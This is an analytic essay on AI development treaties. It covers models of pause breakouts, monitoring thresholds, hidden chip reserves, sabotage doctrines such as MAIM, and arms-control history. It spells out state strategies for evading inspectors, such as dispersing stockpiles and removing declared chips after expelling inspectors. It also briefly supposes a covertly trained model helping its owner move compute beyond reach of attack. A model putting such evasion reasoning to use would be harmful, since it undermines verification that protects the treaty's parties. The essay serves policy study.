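Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a treaty between two countries, a leader and a follower, that both stop improving their AI systems. The leader stops at a higher level. The follower then secretly carries on, and the leader stays paused until it finds out. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, shows that the leader is still ahead when it restarts if

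*D* + *ℓ* < *T*

where *D* is the time it takes to detect the cheating, *ℓ* is the time between detection and restart, and *T* is the follower's catch-up time, meaning how long it needs to reach the level at which the leader stopped. If the pause was due to end before the leader could respond, the leader restarts on schedule and the follower has less time.

Gan assumes that the follower starts six months behind and needs twelve months to catch a leader that has stopped. Both figures follow the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a 2026 post on American regulation. Catching up takes longer than the initial lag because the follower advances partly through diffusion, the spread of methods the leader has already developed. In the model, diffusion closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the gap narrows, and the follower depends on its own slower research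 for the last stretch. Gan infers from the assumed lag and catch-up time that diffusion provides 81% of the follower's progress at the start, but nobody has measured that share.

The catch-up time shrinks as the pause goes on. Gan assumes that both countries keep adding chips, doubling their compute every six months, and that research speed rises with the square root of compute. Research on the same problem therefore goes twice as fast after a year. The follower's visible position does not change during the pause, but a secret project that starts later has more chips.

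| Secret project starts | Time the follower needs to catch up |
|---|---|
| At the start of the pause | 12 months |
| After 1 year | 8.61 months |
| After 2 years | 5.74 months |

A rule that inspectors must detect cheating within ten months would therefore be adequate at the start of the pause but not a year later. The time needed is also shorter if the two countries have similar amounts of compute. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader needs only 4.4 months at the start of the pause, even if it learns nothing from the leader.

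Gan wrote the model as a test for Plan A, under which legal compute keeps growing. If a treaty stopped compute growth, as the MIRI draft could by halting chip production, the window would not shrink in this way.

### How much monitoring would deter a breakout?

A country decides whether to cheat by comparing three outcomes. Let *C* be the value to it of complying, *B* the value of a breakout that nobody answers in time, and *A* the value of a breakout that the rival does answer, which leaves both sides racing. Gan assumes that evidence of cheating turns up at random, at an average rate of *m* findings a month. The chance that none turns up within a response window of *w* months is e^(−*mw*). The expected value of cheating is then

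e^(−*mw*) × *B* + (1 − e^(−*mw*)) × *A*

and complying is at least as good if

*m* × *w* ≥ ln[(*B* − *A*) ÷ (*C* − *A*)]

In words, monitoring has to be more intensive when the window is shorter or when an unanswered breakout is more tempting.

In Gan's example *C* is 2.5, *B* is 3.2 and *A* is 1.0, so the right-hand side is 0.383. With a window of 12 months, monitoring must produce on average one finding for every 31 months of cheating. That gives only a 32% chance of catching a cheater in time. A successful cheater gains 0.7 compared with complying, while one who is caught loses 1.5. A 68% chance of gaining 0.7 and a 32% chance of losing 1.5 roughly cancel out, so a country that weighs only averages has no reason to cheat.

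This might not reassure a cautious government much, since a rival that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. Monitoring would have to be six times as intensive to hold that chance to 10%.

In the example, each country gains 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing, so it will spend no more than that on monitoring. At the cost Gan assumes, that pays for at most one finding per 18 months of cheating. This rate deters a breakout only if the window is at least 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. The follower's catch-up time falls below the critical window 18.9 months into the pause. From then on, the monitoring needed to deter a breakout costs more than either country would pay.

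This date depends heavily on the inputs. Halving the cost of monitoring moves it to month 31.8, and doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start. If the leader needs one month to restart after detecting a breakout, the date moves earlier, to month 14.8. If it needs two months, the date moves to month 10.9. A state that wants a pause to last would therefore gain a lot from keeping its own programme ready to restart.

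### How far to trust the dates

Gan says he has no evidence to guide the values he assigns to survival and strategic control, and he presents the dates as results of his inputs, not as forecasts of how long a treaty would last. The finding that the window shrinks is more robust, since it assumes only that compute keeps growing during a pause.

The model also treats overtaking the frozen leader as a decisive success, which it may not be. Suppose the follower cheats from the first day and the leader doesn't respond at all during a 36-month pause. The follower passes the level at which the leader stopped, but the leader restarts on schedule and is still the first to reach the final milestone, an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. Once the follower is in front, it has nobody to learn from, and its own research runs at only 13% of the leader's pace. The breakout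 would help the follower only if it could use its temporary lead, for example to launch a cyberattack or build a new weapon, before the leader passed it again.

A rival with time to respond may also choose not to. In the example, restarting recovers 1.2 in strategic value and loses 0.8 through extra spending and extra risk of catastrophe, so the leader would restart. Gan then replaces his mild assumptions about risk with those of the AI Futures scenario, in which an immediate race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. Under these assumptions, the leader would prefer to let the follower go ahead during the first six months of the pause. The follower would expect no response, so no amount of monitoring would deter it. Restarting becomes worthwhile only after safety research during the pause has made a race less dangerous. A government that took the strongest warnings about AI seriously might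 therefore be the least able to deter cheating.

Gan also assumes that findings are always true and public. Real inspectors would more often find an unexplained gap in the accounts than proof, and governments could spend much of the time available to respond arguing about what the gap meant.

### What a hidden reserve changes

Gan does not model a hidden reserve, but his simpler formula, which holds the follower's research speed constant, gives a rough idea of its effect. In that version

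catch-up time = ln(1 + *u*) ÷ *δ*

where *δ* is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month and *u* is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader stops. A six-month lead and a twelve-month catch-up imply that *u* is about 3.9 and *δ* about 13%.

More chips speed up only the follower's own research, whose speed grows with the square root of the number of chips. Doubling the follower's research compute makes its own research 1.41 times as fast, which reduces *u* to about 2.8 and the catch-up time from 12 months to about 10. Quadrupling the compute reduces the catch-up time to about 8.2 months.

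Even doubling the follower's research compute would take a very large reserve. If the follower is China in 2029, it has the 18 million H100-equivalents assumed earlier. Gan assumes that a country developing AI at full speed uses half its chips for research, so the reserve would have to contain 9 million H100-equivalents, six times the high case.

The effect of a more plausible reserve depends on whether the breakout is secret or open. Gan assumes the follower can run its whole research programme without the leader noticing. But if inspectors are watching the declared chips, a state can hide only the work it does on undeclared ones. To use the declared chips as well, it has to expel the inspectors, which alerts the rival on the first day.

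| Hidden reserve (H100-equivalents) | Catch-up in secret, on the reserve alone | Catch-up in the open, with 9 million declared chips as well | Time the reserve saves in the open case |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Never | 12 months | – |
| 100,000 | 27 months | 12.0 months | 1 day |
| 500,000 | 22 months | 11.8 months | 5 days |
| 1.5 million | 18 months | 11.5 months | 2 weeks |

These times are illustrative and exclude activation. The times for the secret cases are probably too short, because the formula leaves out the chips a state needs to turn a copied method into a trained model. But it also leaves out the speedup in research as AI systems start to help, which would shorten the times.

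On these figures, a rival would usually have time to respond. A secret breakout using only the reserve takes a year and a half or more, and it would be easiest to notice in its early months, because activating the chips produces far more signs than storing them. An open breakout is quicker, but the rival doesn't have to detect it and so has nearly the whole catch-up time to restart. Even after a two-year pause, when Gan's figure has fallen to 5.74 months, a leader that could restart within two months would keep its lead.

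The danger is greater if the state does not have to repeat a rival's research. Under the MIRI draft, neither side would have a legal model close to the size of Grok 4. With 500,000 hidden chips in servers and a prepared site, a state that already knew how to train such a model could have one within two to four months, including about a month for the training run. That is well inside Gan's critical window.

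The rival could still win this shorter race if it had many more chips ready to use. With 5 million, it could complete the same run in a little over three days, so it could start almost a month after the cheater and finish at the same time. If the treaty had moved the rival's chips into facilities that needed three months of work before they could train anything large, the rival would have to detect the activation almost as soon as it began. The response window depends as much on how the treaty has restricted the rival's chips as on the size of the cheater's reserve.

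### Sanctions, sabotage and strikes

Sanctions would do little against a quick breakout, because the state would already own the chips it needs. If a state with 500,000 hidden chips lost its supply of 100,000 new ones a month, a Grok 4-sized run would take only about three days longer, though a run twenty times larger would take twice as long as it would have with the new chips. Sanctions could do more if the state had forgotten to store something, such as network equipment, but a government that had planned a breakout for years would probably have stored that too.

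A rival might instead try to destroy or disable the project. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang based a 2025 proposal on this threat and called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state would sabotage a rival's AI project before it succeeded, much as the United States has acted against Iran's nuclear programme. The methods range from covert tampering and cyberattacks to bombing data centres.

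Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states would be tempted to sabotage rival AI projects with or without a doctrine, because sole control of superintelligence could let one country dominate the others. They want governments to make sabotage more predictable by agreeing on steps of escalation, discussing which activities would provoke it, and checking each other's projects. They think the threat of sabotage would also give wary states a reason to accept verification.

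The proposal needs the target to be visible and within reach. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) describes the key assumption as a level of AI progress that rivals can monitor for and interrupt, preventing the development of more capable systems. Its author, David Abecassis, doubts that rivals would have time, arguing that once AI systems can do AI research without people, they might reach superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put this at months to years. If Abecassis is right, rivals would have little time for sabotage once the first capable model is running, and a reserve that helped its owner train that model a few weeks earlier could matter far more than Gan's figures imply.

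Political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that chips and data centres are poor indicators of progress, since a better algorithm can matter as much as more hardware. He points to DeepSeek's R1 model, which surprised American officials in January 2025. Progress may also come too suddenly for spies to report in time, or in too many laboratories for them to watch. A state could then miss a real breakthrough or attack a harmless project.

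In one of his examples of a harmless project, China stockpiles advanced chips for a national cloud computing service. American officials conclude that it is surging ahead and begin sabotage, and China retaliates. The example assumes no treaty. Under a treaty, undeclared chips would be a violation whatever their purpose, so a rival would not have to guess what they were for. But it would have to be sure that the chips existed, and a gap of 100,000 chips in the accounts can come from bad records. Bombing a warehouse over a clerical error would be a disaster, and a government that knew this would hesitate even if the warehouse was full of chips.

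Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they attribute the problem to the race for superintelligence itself. They argue that without an agreed framework, frightened states would have even less information and more reason to strike early. This is a fair answer to the claim that MAIM creates the danger, but it doesn't help a rival find a hidden reserve. MAIM depends on each side being able to see and attack the other's projects, so it is weakest against chips that a rival can't see or attack.

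The threat of sabotage could also become more dangerous as cheaters adapted to it. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that important AI projects will probably become much harder to hack. If these projects also resisted other forms of sabotage, only the threat of missile attacks would remain, which they consider dangerously unstable. A secret cluster with no outside connections would already be close to this situation. The rival would have to choose between bombing another nuclear power and doing nothing.

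### Is an idle reserve a harder target than a running cluster?

Chips are much harder to find in storage than in use. Hendrycks and Khoja consider frontier data centres vulnerable partly because they are so large and give off so much heat that their owners can't easily put them underground. Crated servers have neither problem, so a state could store them in a tunnel or an ordinary warehouse and move them if it suspected someone had found them. But a warehouse full of servers is fragile, so a rival that learned its location could destroy the whole reserve in one attack.

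Dispersing a stockpile protects it against attack. Suppose the state divides 500,000 chips among 50 warehouses, and the rival finds and destroys half of them. The remaining 250,000 chips could still finish a training run the size of Grok 4's in about 2.2 months, compared with 1.1 months for the full reserve. To stretch the run to a year, the rival would have to destroy more than 90% of the chips. But each additional site needs guards and managers who could reveal the secret, and the state has to bring the chips together or connect them before they are useful.

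Activating the reserve makes it vulnerable again. The chips have to go to sites with enough power and cooling, and a rival that had identified a few of these in advance could watch them for arriving trucks. The rival could also disable the project without hitting the chips. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* reviews a form of deterrence that includes strikes on energy infrastructure, and destroying a few large transformers could stop a cluster for months if replacements were scarce.

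The state could respond by training at many small sites. Each group of 10,000 chips would need only 13 to 15 megawatts, which is hard to distinguish from a factory's power use, but the sites would have to exchange large amounts of data. If slow connections halved the chips' useful speed, the training run would take twice as long. The rival could also try to detect and cut the links.

A rival would have to strike before training ends, because a finished model is a set of files that the state can copy to other places in hours. Bombing the cluster afterwards would only limit how many copies of the model the state could run. Even if the strikes came during the run, the state could resume from saved versions kept elsewhere, using whatever chips survived. A rival that relies on strikes therefore has only the activation period and the run itself, perhaps two to four months, to identify the sites,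 decide to attack and carry out the strikes successfully. Restarting its own programme would require less certainty about what the state is doing, and the rival could stop again if the alarm proved false.

A reserve also makes attacks on declared data centres less effective as a deterrent. If a rival destroyed every declared chip on the state's territory, the state could still use its hidden chips to train a large model, and it would have much less reason for restraint. The rival couldn't be sure that such a reserve existed but could rarely rule one out, so it would have to plan for the possibility that its first attack would start a longer campaign.

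In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose relying less on stopping a rival in time and more on deterring conflict by making the AI ecosystem resilient, drawing on the measures that stabilised the nuclear rivalry between the superpowers. They want to avoid a race driven by the expectation that the first country to build human-level AI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. If a country could absorb a rival's temporary lead without losing its ability to defend itself or catch up, the rival would gain less from a breakout and the country would have longer to respond. It is uncertain how much resilience is possible, and it might not last long if the most alarming forecasts about superintelligence are correct.

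## Have states prepared for the end of arms treaties before?

Governments have prepared for the end of arms treaties since at least the 1920s, some within the rules and some in secret. The United States and Russia openly kept nuclear warheads in storage that they could load onto missiles later. Under a 2015 deal, Iran gave up much of its capacity to make bomb material, then rebuilt it after the deal fell apart. In the 1930s Japan built warships that appeared to comply with naval treaties but could be converted later. The Soviet Union kept factories ready to make biological weapons, which it had promised never to make. Four cases are too few to show how often a reserve helps the state that keeps it, and any reserve that nobody discovered is missing from the record.

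### Warheads in storage

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each but did not limit warheads in storage. The reserves were therefore legal, and each side knew roughly how large the other's was. The 1991 START treaty worked the same way. Neither treaty required anyone to destroy warheads, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*.

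*Nuclear Weapons Without Limits?* (Knox 2026), a report for the Union of Concerned Scientists, estimates how quickly the United States could return its stored warheads to service.

| Carried by | Warheads deployed | Maximum with the reserve | Time to load the reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombers | 300 | 780 | Weeks |
| Submarines | 970 | 1,920 | About six months |
| Missiles in silos | 400 | 800 | Several years |

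In every row, the warheads already exist in storage, so the time depends on what will carry them. Trucks can bring bombs to an air base in weeks. Submarines have to return to port in turn, and loading the silos requires skilled crews that the United States doesn't have to spare. Similarly, stored chips could sit unused for months until a building with power is available. New START capped missile launchers and bombers at 800 on each side, including those out of service, to stop either country from expanding its deployed force quickly.

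The maximum is also probably more than planners would want. The Federation of American Scientists expects the United States would add 400 to 500 warheads to its submarines, about half of what they could carry, because a crew with only fully loaded missiles cannot launch a small strike. By Knox's figures, Russia could add 1,114 warheads to the 1,718 it deploys, though some analysts think it could add thousands. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) estimates that the increase could be up to 60% and that Russia could arm its bombers within hours or days.

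New START expired in February 2026, and neither side seems to have rushed to use its reserve, though half a year is a short time to judge by. Russian officials said that Russia would keep to the central limits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia’s Nuclear Weapons*. Six months after the expiry, Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association in Washington, told Kommersant that he had no information that the United States had exceeded them, although he said it was preparing to expand (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). Each side may be holding back because it knows the other can respond in kind, which Knox argues would cancel any advantage.

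The American warhead reserve would also take far longer to replace than a chip stockpile. Congress required the government to be able to make 80 plutonium pits, the cores of warheads, each year by 2030, and Knox sees no hope of meeting that date. Even at 80 a year, replacing the roughly 1,800 stored warheads would take more than 20 years. Stored warheads can therefore decide the balance for decades, while stored chips would matter mainly in the first months.

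### Iran's breakout time

The 2015 deal with Iran, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, limited the means of making a bomb because Iran had no bombs to limit. *Timing bombs and the temporal dynamics of Iranian nuclear security* describes breakout time as a creation of the negotiations. American negotiators had instructions to lengthen it to one year and keep it there for a decade or more, according to Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020). Defense One puts Iran's breakout time at the start of the talks at only weeks, while the Arms Control Association (2021) puts it at two to three months.

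Because breakout time depends on both centrifuges and enriched uranium, negotiators could loosen one limit if they tightened another. Before the talks, Iran was running more than 10,000 centrifuges and had enough low-enriched uranium to make about six bombs if enriched further, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program*. The deal allowed 5,060 centrifuges of the oldest type and 300 kilograms of uranium enriched to 3.67%, which was not enough for one bomb.

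The one-year estimate assumed that Iran would use all the machines and material that inspectors knew about. Defense One notes that a breakout using only secret sites would take much longer. Similarly, hidden chips do little to shorten run times for a state that can seize its declared chips.

Iran had what amounted to an agreed reserve, as well as a small secret one. The deal let it keep about 13,000 surplus centrifuges in storage at its Natanz plant, where the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitored them. The deal also required Iran to fill the core of its Arak reactor, a possible source of plutonium, with concrete. In 2019 Ali Akbar Salehi, then head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said on television that Iran had quietly bought a spare set of the core's tubes. The spare tubes made no difference, because the reactor was still unfinished when Israel bombed it in June 2025.

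The United States left the deal in May 2018, while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. Iran waited more than a year before exceeding the limits, and then did so openly and in steps. When it exceeded the enrichment limit in July 2019, its foreign minister, Javad Zarif, said Iran would reverse such steps only if Britain, France and Germany kept their side of the deal, according to the United States Institute of Peace. Even then, Iran would have needed at least a year to make enough material for a bomb.

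By December 2020 the Arms Control Association's estimate of Iran's breakout time had fallen to three or four months. By November 2024 the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation put it at a week or less. Newer centrifuges and uranium enriched close to bomb grade caused most of the decline, so what Iran built after the deal broke down mattered more than what it had kept in storage. The drop took over five years, and Iran's rivals could follow it in the inspectors' reports.

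Iran is not known to have gained a bomb from this, and Israel and the United States attacked it twice, bombing its nuclear sites in June 2025 and starting a war in late February 2026. In November the IAEA still could not establish the location or condition of Iran's 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. By the IAEA's yardstick, that is enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriches it further. Iran has also kept inspectors out of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that it declared in 2025, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

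Inspectors had weighed and recorded this uranium for years, yet within weeks of them losing access it became a hidden reserve. A state could do the same with declared chips by trucking them out of their data centres on the day it expelled the inspectors. It would lose the use of the buildings, but a rival would no longer know where to strike the chips.

### Staying close to a bomb

Scholars call Iran's position nuclear hedging. Under the usual definition, which the Israeli security scholar Ariel Levite gave in 2002, a hedging state keeps, or appears to keep, the ability to build nuclear weapons with its own technology within weeks to a few years, without building them. According to the Arms Control Association's *Timeline of Nuclear Diplomacy With Iran, 1967-2023*, Iran had worked on enrichment, warhead design and delivery systems before the 2015 deal, but it was uncertain whether Tehran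 would ever have decided to build a bomb.

The political scientist Vipin Narang later separated hedgers by motive. One of his types, the insurance hedger, wants the option to build nuclear weapons in case a threat grows or an ally stops protecting it. Analysts often describe Japan this way because it has advanced rockets, a civilian nuclear industry and several tonnes of separated plutonium on its own soil. Inspectors monitor all of the plutonium, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty permits Japan to keep it.

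Hedging is largely done in the open, so it is a poor model for a secret chip stockpile. Rivals can see a hedging state's factories and trained engineers, and may treat it more carefully because of them. Under a compute treaty, the equivalent would be a country with its own chip factories and many engineers who have trained large models. It would have the option to break out even if it hid nothing, unless the treaty removed the factories and the engineers moved to other work. Iran's experience is a warning against relying on hedging, because a state that comes very close to building a forbidden weapon may give its rivals a reason to attack before it can deter them.

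### Japan's convertible ships

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited each major navy's total tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers, and the London Naval Treaty of 1930 extended the limits to smaller warships. The London treaty divided cruisers into heavy ones, which carried 8-inch guns, and light ones, with guns of up to 6.1 inches. Japan had already used its whole allowance of heavy cruisers but could still build light ones.

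Japan built four large light cruisers of the Mogami class, each with fifteen 6.1-inch guns, and designed them so that the navy could later replace the turrets with ones for 8-inch guns. The ships stayed within the limit on guns while the treaty lasted, but they weighed well over the 8,500 tons that Japan declared. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the treaty system, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. The navy did not replace the turrets until 1939 and 1940.

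Japan treated aircraft carriers the same way. It built three submarine tenders and two seaplane tenders, support ships that the limits on carriers did not cover, and designed them so they could be converted into carriers. Four of the conversions took roughly a year each. The fifth, which produced the carrier Ryūhō, took nearly as long, partly because an American bomb hit the ship in the shipyard in April 1942.

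The converted ships made a strong fleet somewhat stronger but did not change the outcome of the war. American aircraft sank Shōhō, one of the new carriers, in its first major battle in May 1942, and four of the five had been lost by the end of October 1944. The United States turned nine unfinished cruisers into light carriers, all in service by the end of 1943, although it had not designed them for conversion. It also built more than a dozen large carriers during the war. Japan's preparation gave it a few extra ships early on, but the United States had more shipyards and overtook it. Stored chips lose their advantage in the same way once a rival's factories are delivering in quantity.

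The Washington treaty's drafters had foreseen some of this and banned peacetime preparations for arming merchant ships, apart from strengthening decks to take guns of up to 6 inches. Japan hid its carriers among naval support ships, which the rule did not cover.

### Soviet factories in reserve

The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which came into force in 1975 and bans developing, making or keeping biological weapons. The Soviet government then expanded its secret weapons programme. Much of the work went to Biopreparat, which presented itself as a civilian maker of medicines and vaccines. The programme kept some weapons in stock, but it also reserved production lines for wartime because many biological agents lose strength in storage. In peacetime, some of the plants with these lines made ordinary products such as pesticides.

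The best-known plant was at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who defected to the United States in 1992, said it could make about 300 tonnes of anthrax for weapons within a year of an order. Nobody gave the order, so the figure rests on his account and on the equipment that American teams later found and helped to dismantle. The Soviet Union collapsed without using this reserve capacity, and it's hard to find any conflict that the capacity influenced.

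The Soviet biological weapons case is more informative about secrecy. The Biological Weapons Convention provided for no inspectors. An anthrax leak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people in 1979, and Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments suspected the truth but could not prove it. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik became the first senior scientist from the programme to defect, and in 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted that the programme had existed.

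Tens of thousands of people worked in the Soviet program. If only 10,000 of them understood its purpose, and each had a 0.5% chance per year of telling the West, about 50 would have done so each year. The actual number was far smaller, so 0.5% is probably too high for a closed state that divides a secret into small pieces. A hidden chip reserve guarded by 200 people could therefore stay secret much longer than that rate implies. But nobody regularly visited Soviet laboratories to ask questions, as inspectors would under a compute treaty.

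The convention also left a gap by forbidding the weapons without mentioning factories. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, by contrast, requires states to destroy or convert their chemical weapons plants. The Soviet Union broke the rules by developing and storing the agents, but a state that kept only an idle factory might have been able to argue that it had complied. A state that stored only chip components might make the same argument under a loosely drafted compute treaty.

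### How chips differ

Chips have lawful buyers and uses, which affects both the cost of a reserve and the ease of building one. Storing a warhead sacrifices little because it does nothing useful in peacetime, but a stored chip could be earning money. If companies would pay $2 an hour for an H100 (an illustrative price), leaving 100,000 idle for a year would forgo about $1.75 billion, more than half of the $3 billion they might have cost. The state would forgo income every year the treaty lasted, though the amount would fall as the chips aged.

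AI chips, unlike warheads, are also sold commercially, so a state could collect them through ordinary companies before a treaty began and would need no weapons programme to explain them. The Soviet case is the closest parallel, since fermentation tanks also have civilian uses. Scher and colleagues think it helps inspectors that chips are expensive and specialised, and that frontier training needs thousands of them. Iran could carry its missing uranium on a few trucks, whereas 12,500 servers would need hundreds.

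Nuclear reserves stay useful much longer than stored chips, which become obsolete within years unless the treaty stops chip development. Some American missiles carry a type of warhead that entered service in 1979, and highly enriched uranium will still be usable centuries from now. If the treaty let chips improve, a state would have to keep replacing its hidden stock to maintain a useful reserve, and each delivery would give inspectors another chance to find it. The Soviet Union dealt with perishable weapons by hiding factories instead. Hiding advanced chip factories would be very hard, because they depend on machines from a single Dutch supplier.

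The biggest difference is in the forbidden product. A second bomb needs as much uranium as the first, so a rival that detects a breakout late can still limit how many bombs the state makes. A state can easily copy a trained model, so its breakout is complete after one successful training run. A late response to a warhead build-up can restore the balance at a higher level, because both sides can keep loading warheads, but a late response to a finished model might not if the model gave its owner a growing lead. Models are also easier to steal than warheads, so both sides could end up with the model after a breakout.

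Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* adds that private companies develop AI, while governments ran the wartime bomb programmes. Some of those companies operate in several countries and employ people who can change jobs, which makes a conspiracy harder to sustain than it would be inside a closed Soviet ministry. A government could still take the companies' chips and run the stockpile with its own staff.

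### Planning for the worst

Designers of AI verification could also learn from nuclear treaties how much certainty to ask for. In *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026), the nuclear analyst Ankit Panda and James McKeon argue that good verification means avoiding worst-case thinking and planning. The more dangerous a technology is, the harder governments find it to dismiss the worst possibilities. American planners, for example, never stopped fearing a Soviet first strike. Panda and McKeon expect the same with AI, where governments fear that a rival will cross a key threshold first.

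New START shows how verification can reduce worst-case planning. While inspections and data exchanges lasted, each side could plan on the other having roughly 1,550 deployed warheads. Russia stopped exchanging data in 2023. In its report on 2024, the State Department could say only that Russia was probably close to the limit for much of the year and may have exceeded it slightly. The Federation of American Scientists now expects planners in both countries to assume the worst more often, which for American planners means assuming that Russia has loaded as many warheads as it can.

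With chips, the worst case is much further from the likely one. If inspectors could say only that up to 1.5 million H100-equivalents might be missing, a cautious rival would plan as if all of them were in servers beside a finished site, although the true number might be zero. The rival would probably then build its own reserve, which the first state would have the same reason to fear. If inspectors could lower the plausible number to 100,000, even without proving that it was zero, there would be much less reason for that fear. Panda and McKeon do not discuss hidden chips, but their argument implies that this partial knowledge would be worth having.

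How much doubt to accept about treaty compliance is a political choice. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* points out that neither number came from a technical expert. The talks produced no complete ban, and the treaty signed that year left out underground tests, which would have required inspections. The article also warns that closer checks on AI can reveal valuable secrets, while protecting those secrets leaves more doubt, which treaty opponents can use to demand even closer checks.

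Panda and McKeon think that AI researchers often mix up two kinds of nuclear verification. The IAEA checks whether countries have diverted nuclear material from civilian use, while arms control lets rival states check each other's compliance with agreed limits. A search for hidden chips would need both, because inspectors would have to trace chips that companies had bought for ordinary business, and Washington and Beijing would each want to check the result themselves.

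They also say that politics has obstructed nuclear verification more than technology has, and they advise doing the technical work before an agreement looks likely. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar in 1988, when scientists from each country measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. In 1974 the two governments had signed a treaty limiting the size of underground tests, but they had never ratified it, partly because they disagreed about how to measure the explosions. The treaty came into force in 1990.

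## Is a reserve worth more to a cheating state than covert training?

A state with 500,000 undeclared H100-equivalents can leave them in crates until the treaty ends, or it can start training on them now. The better choice depends on how long the state expects the treaty to last and on how much easier it is to hide an idle chip than a running one.

### The case for keeping the chips off

Idle chips are harder to detect than running ones and don't wear out through use. At the failure rates assumed earlier, about 90% of stored chips would still work after ten years, compared with 39% of chips that had run continuously. A government caught with hidden chips can also blame a company's bad records, an excuse it wouldn't have if it were caught with a half-trained model that the treaty forbids.

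The reserve is useful only if the treaty collapses. A member of the AI Futures Project, writing about the lessons of Plan A, cites a colleague's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down or degrading significantly within ten years. Friedman's critical essay on the plan, *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, gives the project's figure as roughly 48%. The same project member puts the risk that a covert project overtakes the deal, or comes close enough to force the other side to act, at about 20%. He expects the outcomes of a covert project to be about 1.3 times as bad as those of a breakdown, but considers breakdown the larger risk because it is more likely.

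That ranking compares two ways a treaty can fail, but it leaves out what a cheating state would gain in either case, so it isn't enough to decide how the state should use its chips. The 50% also includes deals that degrade without ending, which might still have inspectors. If only half of that 50% were full collapses, a reserve would have a 25% chance of being useful within ten years.

Past treaties give a crude check on the estimate. The last American–Russian treaty limiting nuclear arsenals expired on 5 February 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START* (2026), about 34 and a half years after the two sides signed the first START treaty. The Iran deal lasted less than three years before the United States left. Two collapses in about 37 years of treaties imply a roughly 40% chance of collapse over ten years, if the risk is the same every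 year. The START treaties alone imply 25%. Two cases are too few for a reliable estimate, and neither treaty limited a technology that companies sell.

Inspectors have little influence over these odds. Friedman argues that monitoring can show whether a state has broken a rule but can't give it a reason to keep accepting the agreement as technology, leaders and relative power change. He adds that the parties would have to trust each other's initial declarations of compute. A state could start a hidden reserve by leaving chips out of its declaration.

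A state might also cause the collapse itself. Plan A would leave each country able to destroy much of the other's compute, at the cost of losing its own. A critic debating the plan with the AI Futures Project objects that it offers no procedure for settling disputes before a country resorts to this. The critic suggests that China could gain by triggering the destruction if its economy came to depend less on AI chips than America's. Hidden chips, which the critic does not discuss, would strengthen that incentive, since their owner would still have working chips after everyone else had lost theirs.

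### The case for training in secret

Covert training would keep a state's engineers in practice and improve its methods every year. At the speeds assumed earlier, 500,000 chips could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's every 33 days, or about eleven a year if they did nothing else. After ten years, a state that had left its chips in storage would have old hardware and, under a strict treaty, a team that had not trained a large model in that time.

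Under Plan A, a covert project could also borrow a lot from legal research, because companies would publish their training code and algorithms. The project member who compared the two risks estimates that 38% of all progress in capabilities would then leak in a form that a covert project could use. He expects 24% to leak if only selected auditors and researchers saw the code and released filtered reports, and 7% if they also worked in long-term isolation with almost no outside contact. These are guesses, and they assume that half of all progress comes from training compute and half from algorithms and data. The owner of a reserve could also use the published methods, but only after it switched its chips on.

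A lead in capabilities may be useful long before any collapse of the treaty. One participant in the online debate about Plan A argues that a secretly trained model, if it were smarter than any legal one, could help its owner move a few percent of the declared chips out of reach of bombing and then run on them. Plan A would also have filled the world with robots and drones that the model could direct. If governments had instead dismantled the chip industry, the model would have to plan an industrial build-up from scratch, which rivals would probably notice and bomb. The participant's argument implies that covert training is more dangerous under Plan A, which allows more AI, even though the hidden fleet would be a smaller fraction of the world's compute.

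In a passage that a reader quotes on the AI Futures Project's blog, the *AI 2040* scenario puts the chance that a covert project stays hidden and progresses fast enough to win at less than 10%, and concludes that the strategy would not be worth trying. This estimate is hard to reconcile with the 20% above. Even if both governments were certain to try and each had a 10% chance, the chance that at least one would win would be only 19%. Most of the 20% must therefore come from projects that lose but get close enough to provoke a response, unless the project member is less optimistic than the scenario.

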